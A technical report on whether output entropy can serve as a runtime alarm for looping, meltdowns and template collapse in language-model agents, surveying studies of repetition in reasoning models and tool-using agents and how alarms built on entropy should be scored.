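# Output entropy as a runtime warning sign for degenerate agent behaviour

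## What entropy measures in a language-model agent

Output entropy measures how widely a language model spreads its probability over the things it could write or do next. It is close to zero when one continuation has nearly all the probability, and high when many are about equally likely. Researchers have linked very low values to AI agents that repeat themselves and very high values to agents whose behaviour has become incoherent. Since a program can compute entropy while an agent is running, it could serve as an alarm that takes little compute. How well such an alarm can work depends a good deal on which entropy it uses, because at least five different quantities are called entropy.

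### From next-token probabilities to actions

In this report, an agent is a language model that works in a cycle. It reads the task, writes some reasoning and an action (usually a tool call, such as a web search or a command to open a file), and reads the result before it writes again. Ordinary software around the model, called the harness, runs the tool calls, keeps the history and stops the run when the agent declares the task finished or reaches a step limit. The record of a run is called its trajectory. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026), a study of how reliably agents complete long tasks, represents it as a₁, o₁, a₂, o₂ and so on, where each action a is followed by the resulting observation o.

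The model writes its part of the trajectory one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each position it computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one:

p_j = exp(z_j / T) / Σ_k exp(z_k / T)

The software then samples a token, meaning it draws one at random in proportion to these probabilities. T is the temperature. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 at T = 1, the odds are 9 to 1. The odds become 81 to 1 at T = 0.5 and 3 to 1 at T = 2. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, and sampling approaches the same behaviour as T approaches zero.

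### Shannon's formula

Claude Shannon's formula reduces a whole probability distribution to one number:

H = −Σ p_j log p_j

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithms are base 2. If the model gives one token a probability of 0.99 and another 0.01 at some position, the entropy there is 0.99 × 0.0145 + 0.01 × 6.64, or about 0.08 bits. If each token has a probability of 0.5, the entropy is exactly 1 bit. Entropy is highest when all the options are equally likely, so the maximum for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens is about 16.6 bits.

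Many papers use natural logarithms instead, and then the unit is the nat (1 bit is about 0.69 nats). Temperature changes the value much more. The pair of tokens with odds of 9 to 1 has an entropy of 0.47 bits at temperature 1, about 0.10 at temperature 0.5 and 0.81 at temperature 2, although the model and its scores stay the same. An alarm threshold therefore means little without the temperature used to compute the entropy. Greedy decoding removes all randomness from the output, but a monitor can still compute entropy from the scores at temperature 1, and the result will usually be above zero.

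In real text, entropy varies greatly from token to token. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) computed it at more than a million tokens generated by Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, as it worked through competition mathematics at temperature 1.0. Just over half the values fell below 0.01, and only a fifth exceeded 0.672. Entropy was lowest at word endings, fragments of code and parts of formulas, and highest at words like "however", "since" and "suppose", where the reasoning could still go several ways. An average over a whole step therefore mostly reflects tokens with almost no uncertainty, and an agent that writes a lot of code will probably average lower than one that writes prose, even when both are working properly.

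Tool results also affect entropy. In a pilot experiment with one agent using a search engine and another using a Python interpreter, *Agentic Reinforced Policy Optimization* (2025) found that entropy rises sharply in the first 10 to 50 tokens after each tool call, and more after search results than after Python output. These rises are ordinary behaviour, so an alarm triggered by any sharp rise would go off after most tool calls.

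### Five quantities with one name

Taricco (2026) warns in the review *Entropy Regularization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that entropy "is not a single operational object". Researchers in that field use the word in many ways, and it also has more than one meaning when applied to language-model agents.

| Quantity | What goes into the formula | When one can compute it | Needs model probabilities? |
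|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | The model's distribution over the next token | At every token, as the model writes | Yes |
| Action entropy | Probabilities of the tokens that spell out one action | Once the action is complete | Yes |
| Tool-call entropy | How often each tool appears in a recent window of the log | After each call, once the window is full | No |
| Semantic entropy | The distinct meanings among several sampled answers to one question | After drawing the extra answers | Not in its discrete variant |
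| Policy entropy | Token entropy averaged over a model's own outputs | During reinforcement learning | Yes |

Anyone who runs an open-weight model has the full next-token distribution. Some commercial providers return log-probabilities (the logarithms of token probabilities), generally for only the few most likely tokens at each position, and others withhold them. To estimate entropy from such a partial list, *Certain but not Probable?* (2025) assigns the remaining probability to a single catch-all token, and notes that the result is likely to be a slight underestimate. This is expected, since merging many unlikely tokens into one can only lower the entropy. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) used only open-weight models in *Last Step Matters*, a study of failure prediction in research agents, because they needed the distributions.

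Action entropy is less of an entropy than it sounds. In principle it would be a sum over every action the agent could take next. *DualSpec* (2026), which deals with agents that search the web and visit pages, begins with that definition and then drops it, because actions are free text and nobody can list them all. Its substitute is the average negative log-probability of the n tokens in the action that the agent actually took:

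−(1/n) Σ log p(t_i | everything before t_i)

Strictly speaking, this is the surprise of one outcome. Surprise averages out to entropy over many draws, but a single reading can be far from that average. In the example with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, the surprise is about 0.01 bits 99% of the time and 6.6 bits the other 1%, while the entropy is 0.08 bits. The normal level of uncertainty also differs between kinds of action. When the agents in *DualSpec* acted without reasoning first, uncertainty was higher for searches than for page visits. Reasoning lowered it for both, but more for searches.

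Tool-call entropy can be computed from the action log alone. Khanal and colleagues take a window of five steps, find each tool's share of the calls, and compute the Shannon entropy of those shares. Five calls to one tool give 0 bits. Three reads, a write and a search give 1.37 bits, and calls to five different tools give 2.32 bits, the maximum for five calls.

Semantic entropy comes from question answering. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) groups sampled answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one. This requires extra model calls, ten per question in the paper's main experiments. Policy entropy, which *HEALing Entropy Collapse* (2026) computes on batches of training prompts, describes a model at a given stage of training and cannot identify a single bad run.

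Some writers also use "entropy" for any kind of disorder in an agent system. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (Liu, 2026) proposes an "Entropy Principle" about a weighted sum of losses in transmission fidelity, task accuracy and knowledge consistency. That sum is not a Shannon entropy, and it has no bearing on whether output entropy works as an alarm.

Token entropy and tool-call entropy can disagree. If an agent opens the same file five times in a row, its tool-call entropy is zero, because one tool has a share of 1 and the logarithm of 1 is zero. Its token entropy could be almost anything. It will probably be very low if the model copies its previous reasoning and call word for word, but it may look normal if the model writes a new justification before each identical call. Conversely, an agent that follows a fixed routine of searching, reading, editing, testing and saving has the maximum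 tool-call entropy for five tools, 2.32 bits, even if the model was nearly certain of every token. The formula also ignores the tools' arguments, so an agent that sensibly reads five different files has a tool-call entropy of zero, just like one that keeps opening the same file.

### Loops, meltdowns and templates

These failures fall into three kinds, though researchers draw the boundaries differently. A loop is repetition without progress. *DeLoop* (2026) counts a loop only when the agent repeats an earlier tool call with identical arguments and gets the same observation back. In one of its cases, a Qwen3-8B agent has to count clusters of online servers on a grid. The agent searches for an unvisited server but never marks the server it finds as visited, so its second and third searches return the same coordinates as its first. *DeLoop* labels a whole run as looping if it contains even one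 such repeat.

*TIDE* (2026), a framework for diagnosing how agents improve or stall within a run, identifies loops from the state of the environment instead. It counts a return to an earlier state as a cycle, and counts a loop only when the agent immediately repeats that cycle. If an agent re-reads an unchanged file twenty steps later, *DeLoop* counts a loop but *TIDE* generally does not, so their loop rates are not comparable. Loops also occur within a single stretch of text. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) found that reasoning models often repeat the same passage at low temperature or under greedy decoding.

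A meltdown is a change within one run from coherent work, which may still be wrong, to disorganised behaviour. Khanal and colleagues list contradicting earlier observations, hallucinating tool outputs and repeating the same tool calls among the signs, so by their definition a loop can be part of a meltdown. This is a problem for any alarm based on tool-call entropy, because repeating one call lowers entropy while jumping between tools raises it.

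Template collapse is harder to spot by reading a trajectory. *RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for reasoning that varies from sample to sample but no longer depends on the input. For example, a puzzle-solving agent might begin every turn with a differently worded promise to study the board carefully, whatever is on the board. Each turn looks fine by itself, so a reader has to compare turns across different boards to notice that the text would fit any of them.

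### The two-sided hypothesis

The idea that entropy can be both too low and too high appears most clearly in writing about training. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book on reinforcement learning for language models, describes three regimes. At low entropy, the model puts nearly all the probability on one or two tokens and generates nearly the same text every time. At high entropy, its outputs are varied but incoherent. In the healthy range between them, a few likely tokens carry most of the probability, but some alternatives still have a chance of being sampled.

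Applied to a running agent, this suggests that entropy far below normal may signal a loop and entropy far above normal may signal a meltdown. There is some support for each half of this hypothesis. Duan, Shieh and colleagues report in *A Research Note on Looping Dynamics in Terminal Agents* that action entropy declines gradually before an agent starts to loop. Khanal and colleagues interpret a spike in tool-call entropy as a sign that the agent has lost any coherent strategy. But the first finding uses entropy computed from the model's probabilities, while the second uses entropy computed from counts of tools in a log, so together they do not establish that both extremes of a single measure indicate failure. Verma's regimes describe a model's average behaviour over a training run, so they do not directly show whether a single trajectory is failing.

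A more basic objection is that good work can have extreme entropy too. For example, a model will have low entropy when the right next step is obvious. Taricco notes that low token entropy may indicate confident reasoning, premature collapse or overfitting. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, stress that agents make mistakes early and confidently, and a confident mistake need not raise entropy. It is also unsettled whether errors go with high or low entropy. *AlphaDiana* (2026), a measurement system for agents on tasks with checkable answers, found a long tail of low-entropy wrong runs under the OpenCode harness, but under the ZeroClaw harness wrong runs had higher entropy than correct ones.

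### Scoring an alarm

Testing the hypothesis requires runs with known outcomes and one score for each run. Token and action entropy give a value at every token or step, so the tester has to choose how to combine these values into one score. Li and colleagues try six ways, including the mean over the run, the highest value so far and the value at the last step. The choice matters because a short burst of high entropy can determine the maximum but barely change the mean.

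The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen failed run has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one. Suppose three failed runs score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and two successful runs score 0.5 and 0.2. The failed run has the higher score in five of the six pairs, so AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0. A value well below 0.5 means that the score is informative but tends to rank successful runs as riskier than failed ones. This would happen if high entropy were treated as a sign of risk under a harness where failed runs have low entropy.

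The AUROC of raw entropy is a poor test of a two-sided hypothesis, in which both unusually low and unusually high entropy signal failure. Suppose half of the failed runs are loops with lower entropy than every successful run, and the other half are meltdowns with higher entropy than every successful run. Two thresholds would separate failures from successes perfectly, but the AUROC would be 0.5. Scoring runs by their distance from the normal entropy level could raise it to 1.0. A poor AUROC for raw entropy is therefore evidence against a one-sided alarm, but a two-sided alarm might still do better.

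How much an alarm disrupts sound runs at a particular threshold depends on its false-alarm rate, which AUROC also doesn't give. This is the share of sound runs, or of sound steps, on which the alarm goes off, and the per-run and per-step rates can differ greatly. If an alarm goes off wrongly on 1% of steps, and the errors are independent, it will interrupt roughly 40% of sound runs that last 50 steps. In practice errors probably cluster, which would lower that figure. When failures are rare, a larger share of alarms will be false. If 50 of 1,000 runs fail, an alarm that catches 40 of them and has a per-run false-alarm rate of 10% will also stop 95 sound runs, so about seven in ten of its alarms will be false.

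## Why models repeat themselves, and what token entropy does in a loop

Language models repeated themselves long before they were used as agents. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues showed in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) that decoding methods that search for the most probable text tend to produce writing that is bland, incoherent or stuck in a loop. Under greedy decoding, about 74% of their continuations ended in repetition, according to *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026). Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues attributed the problem to the training objective in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training* (2019), because it leaves models with too much probability on repeats and frequent words. Xu, Liu and colleagues found in *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) that the more often a sentence already appears in the context, the more probable another copy becomes.

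Better training data and larger models reduced repetition for a while, but it came back with reasoning models, which write thousands of tokens before they answer. The model card for DeepSeek-R1 recommends a temperature between 0.5 and 0.7 "to prevent endless repetitions or incoherent outputs", and the card for Qwen3 recommends 0.6, as Farid (2026) notes in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*.

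### Which models loop, and on what

Pipis and colleagues count a response as looping if the same 30-gram (a stretch of 30 consecutive words or word pieces) appears in it at least 20 times. They chose this strict threshold to avoid counting ordinary repetition as looping. When they tried a looser rule of ten copies of a 10-gram, the share of responses counted as looping under greedy decoding rose from 4% to 49% for QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba. They read responses that only the looser rule had flagged, and nearly all were false positives, such as a solution that kept reusing one algebraic expression.

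The test problems came from the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest. Each model generated 20 responses to each problem at six temperatures from 0 to 1, with up to 30,000 tokens per response and no repetition penalty. Every reasoning model looped under greedy decoding. OpenThinker3-1.5B, a small model trained on QwQ-32B's solutions, looped in 30% of its responses, compared with 4% for QwQ-32B. It looped more on hard problems (51%) than on easy ones (13%). Most of the other models showed the same pattern, but the Phi-4 reasoning models looped more on easy problems. They often found the answer and then repeated statements that they would now write it out.

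A student model that matched its teacher's probabilities perfectly would loop no more than the teacher does, so Pipis and colleagues attribute much of the looping to errors in learning.

Larger commercial models loop less. In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) built 700 arithmetic and logic tasks designed to provoke loops. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B looped on 62% of them, while Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both with thinking on, looped on about 5%. Nearly all the commercial models' loops were runs of digits, and whole sentences repeated in only 0.29% of cases. So most of what researchers know about entropy inside a loop comes from small open models, which loop often and whose token probabilities anyone can read.

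### When the right step is hard to learn

Suppose that at some point in a proof the teacher usually takes the next logical step but sometimes restates a known fact. Restating is easy for the student to imitate, but the next step is hard if the student cannot tell it apart from several other plausible steps. The student then spreads its probability over the plausible steps, which leaves restating as the single most likely option, a result Pipis and colleagues call risk aversion.

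Their Proposition 3.1 makes this exact. There are n equally common kinds of context. In contexts of kind i, the training data contain the hard action a_i with probability 1 − p and the easy action a_0 with probability p. The learner cannot distinguish the kinds, so it has to use one set of probabilities q everywhere. Training minimises the average loss

ℓ = −p log q_0 − ((1 − p)/n) Σ log q_i

subject to the probabilities summing to one. At the minimum, p/q_0 and (1 − p)/(n q_i) must all equal the same constant, and the sum forces that constant to be 1. Hence q_0 = p and q_i = (1 − p)/n. The easy action keeps its full share, and the right action gets only one nth of the share it had in the data.

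With p = 0.3 and n = 5, the easy action has a probability of 0.30 and each hard option has 0.14. Greedy decoding picks the easy action, even though the training data favoured the right one by 7 to 3. Three indistinguishable options would be enough, because 0.7/3 is below 0.3. If the easy action leads back to a point the model has already passed, the model faces the same choice with the same probabilities and cycles.

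The entropy at that choice is 0.3 × 1.74 + 5 × 0.14 × 2.84, or about 2.5 bits, close to the maximum of 2.58 bits for six options. A learner that could identify the right step would have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 and an entropy of 0.88 bits. The learner that is about to loop therefore has nearly three times as much entropy as the one that can identify the right step, and an alarm set to catch low entropy would not go off.

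These figures are for whole actions, and a language model's actions each span many tokens. If the six options were 30-token sentences that differ in their first word and are predictable after it, all 2.5 bits would fall on that first word. The sentence's average would be only 0.08 bits per token, and a monitor that tracks averages could easily miss the choice.

Pipis and colleagues reproduced the mechanism with a small Transformer trained from scratch on a maze-like puzzle. A walk goes from a start node to a root, where five paths branch off and only one leads to the goal. The training walks move forward with probability 0.7 and jump back to the start with probability 0.3, as in the example. Under greedy decoding, the model mostly moved back and forth between the start and the root. It reached the goal in 5.5% of puzzles, well below the 20% expected from choosing a path at random. Shorter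 paths made the choice at the root easier to learn, and the looping almost disappeared.

There is some sign of this in real reasoning too. On one AIME problem about pairs of letters, OpenThinker3-1.5B kept restating that each word is a sorted pair. The researchers cut the response off where the final loop began, then sampled 50 continuations each from OpenThinker3-1.5B and its teacher at temperature 0.7. GPT-5, acting as judge, found a key insight in 34 of the teacher's continuations and one of the student's.

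### Errors that persist over time

Loops can arise even when no step is hard. In another version of the puzzle, the training walks choose among the five paths at random, follow the chosen path to its end, and return to the start if it was the wrong one. A perfect learner gives each path a probability of 0.2. The trained model was off by only about 0.05, but it tended to favour the same paths on every visit. The top-ranked path stayed the same 80% of the time between consecutive visits to the start, and the second-ranked path stayed the same 60% of the time. Greedy decoding never selects the second-ranked path, so the preference can't come only from the model reading its own earlier choices.

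Greedy decoding turned these small preferences into loops. On average, the model visited its most frequent path about 12 times per puzzle, and it solved only 44% of the puzzles. Such small preferences barely lower entropy, so it provides almost no warning of the loops. For example, probabilities of 0.25, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.15 have an entropy of 2.30 bits, compared with 2.32 for the perfect learner.

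OpenThinker3-1.5B did something similar on an AIME problem about divisibility by 22. It repeatedly made the same mistake, reached the same contradiction and started again. The resemblance is loose, because the gap between teacher and student was much larger than in the puzzle. At temperature 0.7, the teacher escaped the contradiction in all 50 sampled continuations and the student in only 19.

### Confidence grows with each copy

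Neither mechanism needs low entropy for a loop to start, but repetition itself then lowers entropy. Pipis and colleagues plotted the highest next-token probability at each step of the two looping AIME responses. The distribution looked fairly normal when the final loop started, and the highest probability then rose towards 1 as the text repeated.

Very little repetitive training data is enough to produce this. In the puzzle with the hard choice, the researchers replaced 0.1% of the training examples with walks that go back and forth endlessly between start and root. The probability of jumping back then rose towards 1 over successive visits, which did not happen without those examples. In the puzzle with five equal paths, the effect required 1% of the data to be repetitive. The 1% figure comes from a corrected version of the paper, after Taehyun Kim pointed out a padding error and the researchers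 retrained their puzzle models. The main conclusions held, and the error did not affect the AIME experiments.

In *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, Chen and Wang (2026) measured how repetition raises next-token probabilities in eleven open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. They gave each model sentences repeated up to 200 times in a row and recorded the probability of every token. After a single copy, the median token probability was already above 0.95, but at some positions the model might still produce a different token. Depending on the model, it took 5 to 71 copies for half of the sentences to reach a probability of at least 0.9 at every position.

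Farid tracked the weak points in loops that GPT-2 had fallen into by itself. For each pass through a loop, he recorded the smallest gap in score between the token that continues the loop and its highest-scoring alternative. The first two columns below give his medians. The other two follow from the softmax formula at temperature 1, ignoring all other tokens for simplicity.

| Pass through the loop | Smallest score gap | Odds of staying in the loop | Entropy at that point |
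|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 0.36 | 1.4 to 1 | 0.98 bits |
| 6th | 2.33 | 10 to 1 | 0.43 bits |
| 20th | 3.63 | 38 to 1 | 0.17 bits |

The gap grew between the second and sixth passes in all 36 GPT-2 loops that Farid could compare, so the rise is not due only to weak loops dropping out of the sample. The gap later levelled off in most loops.

Duan, Pang and colleagues describe a much more sudden change in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, where entropy dropped towards zero as soon as verbatim repetition began. The two accounts are probably compatible. The median GPT-2 loop was 23 tokens long, so six passes take about 140 tokens, and a drop over that span would look sudden on a plot of several thousand tokens.

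Low token entropy is therefore more likely to show that a loop has already started than to warn of one. By the sixth pass, a program that compares strings would have detected the repetition without access to token probabilities. The delay matters little when the loop is a 23-token sentence, but it could matter more when an agent repeats whole tool calls.

Low entropy can also come from confident progress, so the monitor in *CUSUM-Shaped Inference-Time Monitoring and Targeted Re-Decoding for Quantized Small Language Model Reasoning* (2026) combines uncertainty with a direct check for repetition. Training can lower the entropy of normal text further. Healthy text still has occasional high values, which disappear in a deep loop, so the highest entropy in the last few hundred tokens would probably be a better signal than the average, although a long stretch of routine code might produce similar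 values.

Some scores built from the same probabilities cannot detect a confident loop. In *Calibrated e-CUSUM Decoding for Quantized Reasoning Models*, Ettifouri, Belfatmi and colleagues (2026) examined one such score, the log-probability of each sampled token minus its expected value. The expected value is −H, so the score is log p + H, where p is the token's probability and H is the entropy. In a confident loop, p is almost 1 and H is almost 0, so the score is near zero, which is also its average in healthy text.

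### What a higher temperature changes

In the worked example, a sampler takes the easy action 90% of the time at temperature 0.2, 48% at 0.5 and 30% at 1, so raising the temperature breaks up the cycle. But the right step still has a probability of only 0.14 at temperature 1, and no temperature can raise it above one in six, because the model gives it the same probability as each of the other four hard options.

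Pipis and colleagues measured this drawback in a version of the hard puzzle whose training walks sometimes try wrong paths. At temperature 1, their model needed 67.4 steps on average, against 24.6 for a perfect learner, and it solved 72% of the puzzles within a budget that let the perfect learner solve nearly all of them. In the puzzle with five equal paths, where the errors were small, a higher temperature did fix the problem. The model's walks were as long as the teacher's, and it solved about 99% of the puzzles. Real reasoning models behave more like the model trained on the hard puzzle. The OpenThinker students mostly stopped looping at high temperature but still wrote much longer responses than their teacher.

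Temperature also helps less once a loop has deepened. Farid shows that, at low temperature, the chance of leaving a loop during one pass is roughly e^(−Δ/T), where Δ is the smallest score gap. With the twentieth pass's gap of 3.63, the model would escape about once in 38 passes at temperature 1, once in 420 at 0.6 and once in 180,000 at 0.3.

Many systems also use top-p sampling, which keeps only the most probable tokens, up to a total probability of, say, 0.9, and discards the rest. Once the token that continues the loop reaches 0.9 by itself, it is the only candidate left. Chen and Wang call such a position locked. With top-p at 0.9, between 71% and 100% of their test passages, depending on the model, were locked through the last ten copies they measured, compared with none under plain sampling. Entropy computed after the cut is exactly zero at a locked position, while the entropy of the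 model's full distribution might still be 0.47 bits or more, so the full distribution is safer to monitor.

Removing truncation does not eliminate looping. At temperature 0.6 without truncation, Qwen3-4B looped up to the length limit in 53 of 360 structured outputs, such as tables and lists, compared with 59 under its default settings. At temperature 1, it did so in 24.

A temperature high enough to end all loops can make most of the text incoherent. In Farid's tests of GPT-2, 68% of outputs ended in a loop at temperature 0.3 and none did at 0.9. The share of coherent outputs peaked at 82% at 0.8 and was below 25% at both 0.6 and 0.9. Farid also tried raising the temperature only after detecting a loop. With a base temperature of 0.3, this cut looping outputs from 68% to 6%, but 94% of outputs were still repetitive. He attributes this to the text already written, which a change of temperature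 doesn't remove. One of the AIME responses is consistent with this explanation. The student model had already repeated the same mistake several times before its final loop began. When Pipis and colleagues cut the response off at the start of that loop and had the teacher model continue it, all five of the teacher's greedy continuations looped too.

### Loops that never repeat exactly

A model can also repeat itself without copying its exact words. Farid ran Qwen3-0.6B in thinking mode on 18 grade-school mathematics problems, with a budget of 1,024 tokens each. The model reached the answer in 61% of cases at the recommended temperature of 0.6, and in 28% at 0.2. None of the responses at 0.2 contained an exact loop, but the model kept returning to the same step in slightly different words, and 13 of the 18 responses ran out of budget. The sample and the model are both very small, and the difference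 in success could be chance (p = 0.09). Still, Ettifouri and colleagues similarly concluded that the main problem with small compressed models was failing to finish, rather than verbatim looping.

A string comparison and a low-entropy alarm could both miss this kind of circling. The model still has some choice of words each time it rephrases, so entropy may not fall as low as it does in a verbatim loop, even though the reasoning is making no progress.

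This kind of circling may also precede verbatim repetition. Duan, Pang and colleagues sorted the sentences of looping responses into 200 clusters according to the model's internal activations. The responses began to cycle through the same clusters while the wording still varied, and exact repetition followed. Just before the exact repetition, words such as "But" and "Wait" became unusually frequent. These words tend to have high entropy, so entropy might rise before a loop and collapse once it starts. But the evidence for the rise is indirect, because the researchers counted words from a prepared list in 50 looping and 50 sound responses.

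Their own early warning used activations instead of entropy. A simple classifier scored each sentence, and an alarm went off when scores stayed above normal for long enough. Across eight models, the alarm caught 64% to 76% of sentence loops before exact repetition began, on average 1,300 to 1,900 tokens ahead. It also went off on 24% to 34% of responses that never looped.

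## Repeated actions in tool-using agents

An agent can get stuck on one action even while the text around it keeps changing. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of hallucinated actions, gives an example from a simulated shopping site, where the agent has to find an order dated 19 April 2023. It reasons that the order is not on the first page of the order history and clicks element 1492 to open page 2. It then reasons that the order should be on page 1 after all and clicks element 1492 again to go back. It tries for page 2 and then page 1 once more, with the same click each time. The page has no element 1492, so the clicks do nothing.

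Each step would make sense if the previous click had worked. The model seems to treat its stated plan as a report of what happened, and it overlooks the unchanged page. Because the reasoning keeps changing and takes up many more tokens than the click, a monitor that averages token entropy over a whole step could miss this loop.

To test whether models can get out of such loops, Zhang and colleagues cut off histories at the third or sixth repetition and asked several models for the next action at temperature 0. DeepSeek's reasoning model repeated the action without noticing in 21% of cases, the lowest share, though it could not fit some of the longer histories in its context. GPT-4o did so in 35% and Llama-3.1-70B in 59%, the highest share. Other models had produced the histories, so these figures measure only how well models leave a loop they are already in. All the models date from 2024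 and early 2025.

Agents also repeat calls because they have lost the record of making them. Long runs outgrow the model's context window, and many harnesses then replace the older steps with a summary. *DeLoop* measured the effect on Qwen3-8B in CodeGym, a collection of coding problems turned into multi-step tool tasks. At 300 decision points, the model saw either its full recent history or the same history without its latest completed call. It repeated that call in 3% of samples with the record present and in 49% with the record removed. Over whole runs, summarising the history whenever it passed 4,096 tokens raised the share of runs with a loop from 29% to 57%. In a quarter of the summarised runs, however, the agent repeated a call whose exact text was still in its context, so a missing record isn't the only cause.

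### Looping and failure

Looping runs fail more often than loop-free ones. With summarised histories, Qwen3-8B failed 85% of its looping runs and 68% of its loop-free runs, while Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 48% and 12% respectively. The gap appeared in all six models that *DeLoop* compared this way. Qwen3-8B's looping runs also contained 6.5 wasted calls on average, and their transcripts were about 11,000 tokens longer than those of its loop-free runs.

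This correlation could arise without loops causing failure. Hard tasks probably produce both loops and failure, and a run that is going badly tends to last longer, which leaves more chances to repeat a call.

In one of the paper's experiments, a blocker refused any repeated call and returned the earlier result with a warning. The share of Qwen3-8B runs that executed a loop fell from 57% to 6%, but task success rose only from 25.1% to 25.3%. In about 70% of tasks, the agent still proposed calls it had already made, so it continued to waste most of the turns it had previously lost to loops.

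The other experiment trained the model to prefer the action that had eventually broken each loop. This cut Qwen3-8B's loop rate to 6.1%, but success rose only to 25.9%. If a loop by itself added 17 points to the failure rate, removing loops from half the runs should have raised success by almost 9 points. The same training raised success by about 7 points in Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B. Loops may therefore do more harm to models that could otherwise have solved the task, although the training could also have helped in other ways.

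A loop is evidence of trouble that an alarm can report, but it is a poor reason to end a run. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved about half of the tasks in which it looped. When the harness stopped Qwen3-8B as soon as a detector flagged it as stuck, its success rate fell from 25.1% to 21.7%. With 300 tasks, a drop that small could be chance, but stopping did not improve the success rate.

### The claim that entropy falls first

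An alarm would be more useful if it went off before the first repeated call. Duan and colleagues argue that entropy makes this possible in their research note on terminal agents, which type commands into a computer's command line. They report that action entropy drifts from its normal level tens to hundreds of turns before repetition begins.

Their method compares two sets of action entropies. The baseline comes from behaviour without loops. The sliding window holds the entropies of the agent's most recent actions, and after each turn the newest value replaces the oldest. The method then uses a Mann–Whitney U test to check whether the values in the window tend to be lower than those in the baseline.

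The test pairs every value in the window with every value in the baseline. U is the number of pairs in which the window's value is lower, with ties counting as half. Suppose the window contains 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, and the baseline contains 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9. The first two window values are below all four baseline values and the third is below three, so U is 11 out of a possible 12. Dividing 11 by 12 gives 0.92, which is the AUROC for telling window values from baseline values. An AUROC near 0.5 would mean no difference.

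The seven values could have fallen into the two groups in 35 ways, and only two of these give a U of 11 or more. The one-sided p-value, the probability of getting 0.92 or higher by luck, is therefore 2/35, or about 0.06. Because the test uses ranks, a single burst of entropy after a surprising tool result cannot dominate it as it could an average.

The p-value can mislead in a running agent, however, because the test assumes independent values and an agent's consecutive actions often resemble each other. The monitor also runs a new test at every turn, so a 5% threshold would probably cause a false alarm at some point in many sound runs of 200 turns. With plenty of data, even tiny differences become significant. With 50 actions in the window and 5,000 in the baseline, a difference would be significant at the 5% level if window values were lower than baseline values in only 57% of pairs. To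 find a usable threshold, developers would have to run the monitor on sound runs and count how often it goes off.

The note's summary doesn't give such a count. It calls the warning reliable but gives no false-alarm rate, and its only figure for the lead time is "tens to hundreds". It also doesn't mention matching the baseline by turn number or context length, which could matter a great deal because loops tend to come late. In *DeLoop*, with full histories, 2% of Qwen3-8B's first five steps were repeats, compared with 14% of steps 15 to 19. If entropy falls as any run gets longer, the turns before a loop will look abnormal against a baseline made up mostly of earlier turns, even if the fall has nothing to do with looping.

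There is little evidence on whether entropy falls as a run gets longer. *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (2026) includes a small probe of three coding runs. The researchers restarted the agent four to six times from each of ten points and computed the entropy of the actions it took. The rank correlation between entropy and position in the run was 0.07, so no trend was visible. But the runs lasted only 8 to 29 steps, so this is weak evidence about drift over hundreds of turns. At half of the points, every restart produced the same action, so an entropy estimate of zero at a single step is not unusual.

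### Acting on the warning

Duan and colleagues then tested two interventions. Adaptive temperature makes the agent's token choices more random when needed, and summarisation rewrites the agent's history.

| Model | Loop rate without intervention | With adaptive temperature | With summarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klear-8B-SFT | 26.7% | 22.9% | 24.5% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B | 13.7% | 8.2% | 9.6% |

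At best, the interventions removed about 40% of Qwen3-Coder's loops, but only 14% of Klear's. The paper recommends summarisation for strong models because it preserves accuracy better. The loop reductions don't measure how well the warning worked, since a loop could remain because the warning missed it or because the intervention failed. Applying the same interventions at random moments would provide a useful comparison. If they worked equally well, the entropy signal would have contributed nothing.

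In *DeLoop*, by contrast, both interventions increased looping. Raising Qwen3-8B's temperature from 0 to 0.7 increased its loop rate from 57% to 63%, although success also rose, from 25% to 29%. Summarisation doubled the loop rate. The results may differ because the studies applied the interventions differently. *DeLoop* used the higher temperature throughout the run and summarised whenever the history grew long, whether or not the agent was in trouble. A summary could plausibly help an agent that is already repeating itself by removing the repetitive history, but deprive one that is working normally of records it needs. *DeLoop* also labels a run as looping after a single exact repeat, so a slightly more varied agent that runs for longer can easily score worse.

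### Does entropy fall before or after a loop begins?

An early decline in entropy is hard to reconcile with what Pipis and colleagues saw in text loops. There, the next-token distribution looked fairly normal at the start of the final loop, and confidence rose only as the text repeated. There is evidence from agents both for and against an early decline.

*TIDE* found that average action entropy was lower on loop steps than on other steps, and it attributes most loops to overconfidence. But its loop steps all come after at least one full pass through a cycle, so the repetition itself could have lowered the entropy. The result is consistent with either explanation.

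*DeLoop* took 150 points at which Qwen3-8B had repeated a call for the first time in a run, rebuilt the history up to each point, and sampled the next action eight times at temperature 0.7. The model repeated the call in 16.5% of samples when the history showed the earlier call, and in 53% when it didn't. A model that was certain of the call would have repeated it nearly every time. In a separate probe of 250 loop points, the model gave the repeated call a lower probability than the action that later broke the loop in 49.6% of cases. These averages could hide some points where the model was certain, but they suggest that many action loops, like text loops, begin without much confidence.

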